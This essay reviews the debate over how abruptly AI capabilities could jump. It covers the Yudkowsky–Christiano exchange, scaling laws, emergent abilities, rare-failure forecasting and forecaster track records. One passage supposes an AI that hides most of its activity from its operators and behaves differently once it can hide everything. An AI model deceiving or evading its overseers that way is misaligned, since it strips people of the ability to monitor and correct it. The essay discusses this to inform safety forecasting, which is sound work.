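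His main argument was that small improvements to a system can produce large changes in what it does. He compared an AI that improves itself with a chain reaction. If each reaction triggers an average of 0.999 more, the chain shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations. If the average is 1.001, it grows by about the same factor. Similarly, an AI would soon stop advancing by itself if each improvement led, on average, to slightly less than one more, but it could keep going if the average were slightly above one.

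Christiano had written that before incredibly powerful AI there would be AI that was merely very powerful. Yudkowsky replied that such statements are often true but irrelevant. An hour before Fermi's pile became critical, it was nearly critical but produced no useful power. Likewise, a year before Bitcoin, nobody was running a cryptocurrency with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

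Yudkowsky gave most weight to human evolution. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of our brain's machinery but far less than 10 per cent of our effect on the world. Natural selection had added relatively few genes, yet humans could learn to build nuclear reactors, although their ancestors had only needed to make hand axes and outwit each other. He concluded that some small changes in the design of a mind greatly widen what it can do, and that AI developers might come across one.

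A jump could also come from an AI's incentives. In one of his examples, an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has good reason to behave, because its operators would catch it if it didn't. A slight improvement that let it hide everything would remove that reason, and its behaviour would change completely.

### Christiano's case for smaller versions first

Christiano based his argument on what people would do once AI became valuable. If a developer can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, he argued, somebody could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that was merely extremely profitable. Whatever the most dangerous system does, he told Yudkowsky, "there were earlier systems that could do practically the same thing". By his reasoning, if a system could improve itself beyond human control in a day, an earlier one would already have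 done so over a month, years before.

On this view, jumps are most likely where people have invested little. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the world's best Go players. Christiano answered that individual programmers had written earlier Go programs, whereas DeepMind was a large laboratory, and that even this change put AlphaGo only a few years ahead. He expected companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI before it could transform the world, leaving few easy gains for a newcomer.

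He also answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, so their uselessness shows little about how usefulness grows when engineers are working hard to increase it. Yudkowsky replied that the small change that produced humans is possible regardless of what evolution was selecting for. That is true, but the example doesn't show that engineers would reach such a change before they had built many less capable but profitable systems.

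Christiano's kind of takeoff could still be very fast. He imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research after a year, again after another six months, and again after three more. If the intervals kept halving, they would total only two years. The curve is smooth, but like the hyperbola for ships, it can't continue forever.

The history of technology gives Christiano some support. In a post on patterns in major inventions, AI Impacts reports that the first version of a new technology is almost always poor. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin made too little to save its first patient. It also reports that lesser-known advances usually came shortly before a major invention. The post's author saw a roughly 50 per cent chance that at least one of these generalisations is mostly wrong, and warned that the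 sample of technologies was biased.

The clearest exception the author knew of was the atomic bomb. Its designers worked in secret with very little material and had to solve many practical problems before they could test anything, so their first device was already a usable weapon. But the bomb did have a weak predecessor in Fermi's half-watt pile, which ran two and a half years before Trinity. People who knew about the pile had real warning, but it would not have helped a forecaster who waited for a weak atomic bomb or for nuclear power to show up in economic statistics.

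Yudkowsky's example is therefore partly awkward for him. Fermi's team predicted the critical size from piles that produced no useful power, because they knew what to measure. AI has no agreed equivalent of k. When Christiano suggested comparing the rate of progress in 2021 with that in 2022, Yudkowsky asked what would even go on the vertical axis.

### Which nuclear jump resembles AI?

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons can easily confuse the jump that happens inside a pile within moments, when k passes 1, with the jump in the power of the world's explosives between 1940 and 1945. Grace notes that Yudkowsky's analogy concerns the pile, whereas the 7,000-year figure concerns the explosives.

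As she had argued, the jump in explosives came more from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy than from the chain reaction. She sees no obvious counterpart to that gap in AI, and warns against inferring from the bomb that AI is especially likely to arrive abruptly.

Her argument means that Yudkowsky can't use the size of the jump in explosives as evidence for his view, but it doesn't refute him, because his argument depends only on the nuclear pile. He would have to show separately that AI research contains a threshold like k = 1, and that crossing it leads to a large change before people can respond.

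### Is cost the right measure?

Some critics object that cost per ton of TNT is the wrong way to judge the bomb. Strategy changed after 1945 because one aircraft could destroy a city, which followed from the energy in a kilogram of uranium. Physicists could estimate that energy in advance, but an economist studying the price of explosives would have had no reason to expect anything unusual. The critics also suspect that a historian who chooses the measure afterwards can make almost any jump disappear.

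They have a strong case about military power. The largest American bombers of the war could carry about nine tons of ordinary bombs, so an air force would have needed more than 2,000 flights to drop 20,000 tons. The price of the explosive doesn't include those aircraft and crews. A general should have cared about the cost of destroying a target, which probably did fall sharply.

Cost is still relevant to Christiano's argument, which is about the value investors get for their money. But a ton of TNT on the ground in New Jersey is worth much less to an army at war than the same explosion over its target. The flat cost figures are therefore weaker evidence for smooth progress than they first appear.

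The choice of measure can easily create a jump. The 1858 telegraph cable was a large jump in speed for short messages but not for long ones. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, far less time than a ship needed, but Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea.

Readers had the same argument about AI in the comments on the 2021 debate. Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend on a standard test of predicting text when it appeared in 2020. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that nobody could tell from this smooth curve what the model would be able to do. Both can be right, because predicting a particular ability also requires knowing how it depends on the quantity that is improving smoothly, as the missile's range depended on its speed.

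Rob Bensinger of MIRI questioned whether past jumps are relevant at all. In a later discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he asked readers to suppose that some algorithm could do scientific research as well as a person without enormous computing power. Such an algorithm either exists or doesn't, and he could not see why the usual size of past innovations should bear on the answer. His objection seems too strong. The existence of a warm superconductor was also a fact of nature, yet people who didn't know whether one existed could still learn something from how often earlier searches had led to a large jump. But a base rate taken from bridges and ships is weak evidence about algorithms, and a good measurement of the mechanism should quickly outweigh it.

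### What each side would count as evidence

Christiano wanted to settle the matter by betting on near-term events. He predicted that Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, would quickly reach an income of less than $10 million a year, which would then roughly double annually. He said he would be astonished if somebody spent $1 billion on a technology and suddenly earned $100 billion a year from it. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion within one year.

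Yudkowsky's predictions were less definite. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He agreed that a year in which AI clearly caused the world economy to grow by 10 per cent would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Christiano thought such a year very likely to come before any catastrophe. An AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 would favour Yudkowsky's view, since he thought it more likely than Christiano did.

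A few weeks later, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, flatly contradicted Christiano's view of present-day AI, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into the problem. He had recently mentioned another result as slight evidence in Christiano's favour.

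Yudkowsky and Christiano both recognised a difficulty with all these tests. Each would forecast the next few years mainly by extending existing trends, so they would often agree until shortly before the events they disagreed about. Christiano accepted that their real disagreement might not lead to different predictions before then, but said that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't claim that past events had vindicated him.

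Christiano also worked out how much they could learn from betting on surprising events. Suppose there are eight such events, and he gives each a 4 per cent chance while Yudkowsky gives each 12 per cent. If none of them happens, the evidence favours Christiano by

(0.96 ÷ 0.88)⁸ ≈ 2

If exactly one happens, it favours Yudkowsky by

(0.12 ÷ 0.04) × (0.88 ÷ 0.96)⁷ ≈ 1.6

An observer who began undecided between the two men would therefore be only about 67 per cent confident in Christiano if he won all eight bets. If Yudkowsky won just one, the observer would be about 62 per cent confident in Yudkowsky.

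## Predicting large AI models from small ones, 2020 to 2026

Christiano and Yudkowsky could not agree on what to plot, but companies that train language models can measure one quantity in small models and predict it in large ones. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers measure its error as the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that gives the right token a probability of 10 per cent has a loss of 2.3 on it, and one that gives it 50 per cent has a loss of 0.7. A scaling law is a fitted formula that links the loss to a model's size, its training data or its compute (the amount of arithmetic used in training). The largest models cost too much to train twice, so developers fit the formula to cheap runs and extend it to larger ones.

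### Fitting the curve

The most widely used formula, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised in 2022, is

loss = E + A ÷ p^α + B ÷ d^β

where p is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and d is the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no amount of scale removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The developer trains small models of several sizes on different amounts of text, then chooses the five constants that best match their losses. Compute is roughly 6 × p × d, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. With the best choice at every budget, the formula reduces to

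loss = E + a ÷ C^b

where C is compute.

Forecasters can easily get the floor wrong. Three small runs, each with ten times the compute of the last, might have losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. If the floor, E, is 1, the loss above it shrinks by a fifth each time, and a run with 10,000 times the compute of the third should reach 1.52. A forecaster who assumed no floor could draw a curve through the first and third runs, miss the middle one by less than 1 per cent, and predict 1.32 for the same large run.

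Early scaling laws also conflicted. In 2020 a team at OpenAI concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, whereas Hoffmann's team found that both should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed the OpenAI team's advice trained their models on too little text. Later researchers traced the conflict to choices such as which parameters to count and how to tune the small models, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026).

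Tuning means searching for good settings, such as the size of each training step. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with 268 million. They could see no law when they tried only four combinations of settings at each size. A rough one appeared with 64 combinations, and it was accurate with 256. Small models are harder to tune. About 8 per cent of random settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28 per cent for a 134-million-parameter model. Four random tries would therefore find a good setting 28 per cent of the time in the small model and 73 per cent in the large one. A single measurement doesn't reveal that a model is badly tuned, just as it didn't reveal the impurities in the graphite that misled British and German physicists.

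Extrapolation compounds small errors even with thorough tuning, and these test models were only about eight times as large as the largest models used for fitting.

### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had already described a much longer extrapolation. OpenAI's researchers fitted a scaling law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute of GPT-4, then the company's newest language model. They used it to predict GPT-4's loss on a collection of the company's own code that they had kept out of the training data. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training started, without using its early results, and the final loss was very close to the predicted value.

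They also predicted how often GPT-4 would write correct programs for HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The formula was

average of −log(pass rate) = α ÷ C^k

A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so the researchers kept only problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. They set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered their predictions before training ended. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one they chose to show. They report that their predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

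OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 were impressive, but OpenAI chose which ones to publish and withheld the model's size and compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. More importantly, the method works only on problems that small models already solve occasionally, which excludes those where a sudden new ability would appear. OpenAI published no advance forecast of GPT-4's improvement on a simulated bar exam, where it scored around the top tenth of human candidates and GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth.

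OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that was still hard to predict. This task asks whether somebody was right to take a bet, including cases where a good bet lost. Earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI doesn't report trying to forecast this result, but anyone who had extended the earlier curve would have predicted a further decline.

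### Emergent abilities

A year earlier, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had collected dozens of sudden improvements. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the smaller models' results alone could not have predicted it. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did so only at 68 billion, with about five times the compute. The threshold therefore depends on the family of models as well as the ability, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it.

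Experts could easily misread the failure of a model that was still too small for a task. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its design might be at fault and that a model that reads in both directions might do better. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times the compute.

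### The scoring-rule reply

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers create such jumps by how they mark the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, each token is right with probability p, and the marker gives credit only if every token is right. If the errors are independent,

chance of a correct answer = p^L

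For an answer of 50 tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 10 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A test with few questions makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions and 90 per cent accuracy per token, a tester would see no correct answers about 60 per cent of the time and might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

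The GPT-3 family behaved roughly as the formula predicts, even though real errors are not independent. Schaeffer and colleagues gave its models four-digit additions and two-digit multiplications. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared, although the models' answers were the same. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. They also found that two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice marks, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. Finally, they produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

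Reactor operators use a similar method when they plot the inverse of the neutron count. Strict marking is still often appropriate, because a program with one wrong token in 50 may not run, and somebody worried about AI systems breaking into computers cares whether the whole attack works. The reply gives forecasters a better quantity to extrapolate, but the practical change can still be abrupt.

### Jumps that remain

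Changing the score does not remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) retested models on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. Instead of marking answers right or wrong, they used two other measures, the probability the model gave to the correct option and a squared-error score. On both, performance stayed flat until the model's training loss fell below a certain point, then improved.

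Multiple-choice scores also depend on how much probability a model gives the wrong options. If the probability of the correct option rises from 20 to 30 per cent while that of a wrong option rises from 15 to 35, the model now gets the question wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies these changes in the probability of wrong options as the reason such scores are hard to predict from scale.

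Chance during training also matters. Developers start each model from random numbers, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) shows that models differing only in this starting point can fall into two clusters, those that can do a task and those that can't. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous score on addition problems. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten versions of each of five small models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable moments, when a model learned which earlier tokens to use for the task.

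An average over many versions of a model can hide sudden jumps in capability. If three versions in ten succeed at one size and seven in ten at the next, the average rises gradually, but a developer who trains a single large model gets either a success or a failure. The fusion modellers of 2022 could estimate how much luck mattered from repeated shots, but a company that can afford only one full-sized run has to estimate it from smaller models.

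*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that scoring rules explain only some of the reported jumps, and that researchers still can't say in general which ones reflect a real change inside the model.

### Moving the threshold by fine-tuning

If every existing model is guessing at random on a task, a forecaster has no rising curve to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got round this by giving weak models extra training on examples of the task, which is called fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher loss, meaning while it is still weaker in general, and more examples move that point further. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on various numbers of examples, D, and fitted

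loss at which the ability appears = k × (log D)^α + c

They then set D to the small number of examples a user would put in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formula to 3-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model, and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They then left out the stronger 3-billion-parameter versions to see how early the method worked. It could predict the jump on exam questions and mathematics problems from models with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it, but on common sense and grammar it needed models with about half. Forecasts from weaker models failed, some by so much that they fell outside the chart's range.

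In a further experiment with Meta's LLaMA 2, Snell and colleagues predicted that models would start solving problems from APPS, a hard programming test, at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They converted this loss into a model size of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no model that large to test. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 in the loss could mean misjudging the size by a factor of two or three.

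A developer planning to use ten times as much compute would be beyond the method's tested range. Snell and colleagues contrast their factor of four with the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's coding score. They attribute the difference to OpenAI having started from a curve that had already begun to rise.

### Watching for a precursor

Another approach is to examine a model's internals during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied how small models learn to continue a sequence seen earlier in the same text. To do this, a model first needs a component that looks back at the previous token. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting point and recorded when this component formed. The ability followed a median of 975 training steps later, about 15 per cent of the run. A warning based on the loss was equally good at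 ranking the models by when they would gain the ability, but it came only 50 steps ahead, when the jump had practically started.

Howe then applied the rule, without further changes, to new models. It predicted an interval of 300 steps, and the ability appeared within that interval in 10 out of 10 models with a different design and 9 out of 10 trained on a different artificial language. But when Howe halved the learning rate, the delay between the warning and the ability more than doubled. A proportional rule, which predicts that the ability will appear at about 1.19 times the step of the warning, did better and passed all five of its new tests.

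To count false alarms, Howe also built models that could never acquire the ability. There were no false alarms in the original artificial language. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, the component formed in all ten blocked models, causing a false alarm each time. Requiring a slight improvement in the model's behaviour as a second sign removed all the false alarms. The work is careful, but it comes from a single author and concerns one simple ability in very small models.

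### Rare behaviour and the tail of a small sample

A model can also surprise its developer without getting any larger, simply because more people use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that a test of a few hundred requests would miss. Instead of noting whether a request produced a harmful answer, they measured the probability, p, that it would, and converted it to a score:

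score = −log(−log p)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores in a sample rise by a constant amount each time the sample grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores and extended it. If the worst request in 100 has a 0.06 per cent probability of producing a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 1.1 per cent probability, their scores are about −2.0 and −1.5. Adding 0.5 to the score for each further tenfold increase gives a probability of 6.6 per cent for the worst request in 10,000 and 19 per cent for the worst in 100,000. A developer who had seen no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 requests would then have reason to expect some among a much larger number.

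They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of up to 90,000 requests. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. For safety, it is better for a forecast to be too high than too low. The forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

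With only ten points, a different sample of requests can change the line considerably. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one particular wording, which takes less compute than checking every possible harmful answer. Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the old ones fail. Popular models receive billions of requests a day, far beyond the range of these tests.

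A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), describes a more efficient way to measure each request's risk. Its test on new requests used 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 to forecast the other 70 per cent, so the forecast covered only a little over twice as many requests as the sample.

### Fits to test scores

Most developers want to predict ordinary test scores, and many do it in two steps, predicting loss from compute and then scores from loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked the second step on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit or showed no trend.

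The results also depended on the details of the experiment. Two teams tested their models on ten of the same tasks, and on three of them the teams found clearly different trends. One of the three appeared to have no trend in one team's results only because that team's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the 28 failures might therefore become predictable with a wider range of models or better measurements. The 39 per cent figure is a good reason to check that a particular task shows a trend before extending it, but it is not a base rate for abilities in general.

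Researchers have since improved the fits. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts scores directly from compute, without first predicting the loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on public records of other models' training. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, 44 per cent lower than the usual S-shaped curve's. Both methods need past results that resemble the future ones. In February 2026 *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* still described forecasts of task scores as much noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss.

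Small models are more dependable for choosing between two options. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that a project called DataDecide used models with 0.01 per cent of the target compute to predict which training data would give better results, and was right more than 80 per cent of the time on several well-known tests. However, a developer can rank two datasets correctly without knowing what a model trained on either will be able to do.

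The same paper describes PassUntil, a method for measuring very low success rates by having a model try a problem until it succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts scores zero on an ordinary test, but PassUntil can distinguish it from one that succeeds once in 1,000. If those rates rise steadily with scale, a forecaster can extrapolate them before the ability shows up in normal use.

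### Near the threshold, or along a curve

Some of these methods measure close to a threshold, as Fermi's team did while its pile grew, and others only extend a curve.

| Method | Longest successful test | How it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling law for loss, OpenAI | 10,000 times the compute | extends a curve with no threshold in it |
| Coding pass rate, OpenAI | 1,000 times the compute | extends a curve that has started to rise |
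| Fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues | about 2 to 4 times the compute | finds the threshold in altered models and extrapolates to unaltered ones |
| Internal precursor, Howe | roughly the last sixth of the time before the ability appears | measures close to the threshold |
| Tail of a sample, Jones and colleagues | up to about 1,000 times the requests | extends a curve whose shape comes from statistical theory |

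The longest forecasts are about quantities that change smoothly. OpenAI could extrapolate the loss by a factor of 10,000 because the loss never changed abruptly, but it isn't enough on its own to tell what a model can do. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if their loss is the same. That makes the loss useful for comparing designs, even when nobody knows in advance what those abilities will be.

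Forecasting from fine-tuned models is like estimating the critical size of a pile of ordinary uranium from piles of enriched uranium, which become critical at a smaller size. A physicist could calculate the effect of enrichment, but Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold, and they chose their formula because it fitted the results. This is probably partly why their forecasts fail so soon.

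Howe's method is the closest to the indium foil that Fermi's team checked every morning. A developer could use it by saving copies of a large model during training, checking each for the precursor, and pausing the run if it appeared. But the developer would need to know what to look for. Researchers had already found the precursor of sequence copying by studying models that could copy sequences. For a more dangerous ability, they might have to study a model that already had it. Fermi's team, by contrast, could calculate how the neutron count would behave at the critical size before anyone had built a critical pile.

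## Panels and trend lines tested on AI progress, 2016 to 2026

Most forecasts of AI progress rely on expert judgement or trend extrapolation, because no equation gives the date when an AI system will pass a particular exam. Forecasters can check these forecasts fairly quickly, because researchers test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a definite score. The record of forecasts is short, but it lets us compare several methods on the same questions.

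### Competition mathematics, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, opened a contest to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. He recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions, and offered $5,000 in prizes per question. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared their first forecasts with the results.

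| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to mislead) | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected it to roughly double, but it rose sevenfold. On both MATH and MMLU, the result fell outside the range the forecasters had thought 90 per cent likely. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter, but this was not the main reason for the error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without such a limit, and the 2022 score was already at the 75th percentile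 of its forecast for 2026.

The forecasters had results from only a couple of models, all of them low. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested checking how scores on other benchmarks had changed soon after their publication. On one, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year. Collecting such cases would have given the forecasters a base rate for sudden improvement and a good reason to widen their ranges.

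Timing also affected how accurate the forecasts looked. Google published the 50.3 per cent result, from its Minerva model, on 30 June 2022, the date for which the forecasters had to predict the best score. If Google had published a day later, the forecasts would have looked far more accurate. Any record score depends on when a laboratory finishes a model, so the accuracy of a forecast for a single date is partly luck.

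Steinhardt suspected that most AI researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters, since the forecasters' high figure for 2025 had surprised him. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats this as a finding, but Steinhardt was relying mainly on conversations. When researchers made formal forecasts the next year, they did rather well. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH score for June 2023, 69.6 per cent, was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th.

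One of his methods was to list ways to improve the MATH score and estimate how much each would add. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 percentage points, and the actual gain was about 18. He had correctly named most of the causes, but forgot that larger new models would also train on more data. He also hadn't considered that a new record-holder might lack one of its predecessor's advantages.

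Steinhardt ranked the public forecasting site Metaculus and himself first, AI experts next, and two groups of superforecasters last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests using results like these to decide whose long-range forecasts deserve most weight, but two benchmarks provide little evidence. The experts and one group of superforecasters had also made forecasts for 2024 instead of 2023, so Steinhardt had to compare their forecasts with Metaculus's later expectations. Metaculus could also overestimate progress. Its median forecast for June 2023 in *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3 per cent, nearly seven points too high.

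### The 2022 tournament

The experts and superforecasters in that ranking came from a larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. It brought together 169 people to make predictions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons. By 2025 the Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

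| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Their mistakes on the four questions were not independent, because better language models raised all the scores, so anyone who underestimated the models would get every question wrong.

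The superforecasters erred partly because they missed recent news. In the first round, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that the MATH score would exceed 55 per cent by 2024, even though Minerva passed 50 per cent around the time they answered. They later raised their forecasts. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better partly because they heard about Minerva in time.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Facilities that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So people who underestimate AI progress don't necessarily underestimate technological progress in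 general.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than continuing the trend. This is a strong result for trend extrapolation, though many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts for MATH.

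The Institute also found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy and their views about catastrophes by 2100, so success on these questions gives little indication of whom to believe about the distant future.

### A gold medal at the olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six hard problems each year for the world's best school students. Yudkowsky and Christiano had also forecast whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would reach the gold standard, and they settled the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more, which Christiano treated as exactly 16.

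In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened. Yudkowsky had thought it less likely than not, but his probability was twice Christiano's and about seven times the superforecasters'.

An observer who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by

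0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2

or 67 per cent to 33. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84, about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky had more to gain because he had given the higher chance to something both considered unlikely. A factor of two may be too generous, since neither had studied the question for long, as one reader objected.

Christiano warned in advance that the result would be a poor test of trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had worked on machines that prove theorems, so the field was also a poor test of his claim that progress is smooth where investment is heavy. But he said a gold medal would raise his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 per cent.

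The size of the advance is also uncertain. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. The sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. The medal threshold is fixed, so solving one more problem of a familiar kind was enough to reach it, an outcome that had been forecast at 8 per cent.

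### Surveys for 2025 and 2026

AI's progress on ordinary skills also surprised the experts. In mid-2022, machine-learning researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that ChatGPT appeared a few months later.

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers for predictions and received 421 responses. Half of these people expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they were not a typical sample. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

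| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
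| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Many respondents probably already knew about a large part of the FrontierMath jump, so the forecast is probably less remarkable than it looks. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score from 2 per cent to about 25 within months of the benchmark's release, and the organisers added its results to the survey several weeks after opening it. Predicting a rise from 25 per cent to 40 is much easier than predicting one from 2 per cent to 40.

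Some respondents said their Cybench forecasts were low because they had expected the benchmark to be hard and hadn't extended the trend in its scores. Others said they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that might suggest their models were good at hacking.

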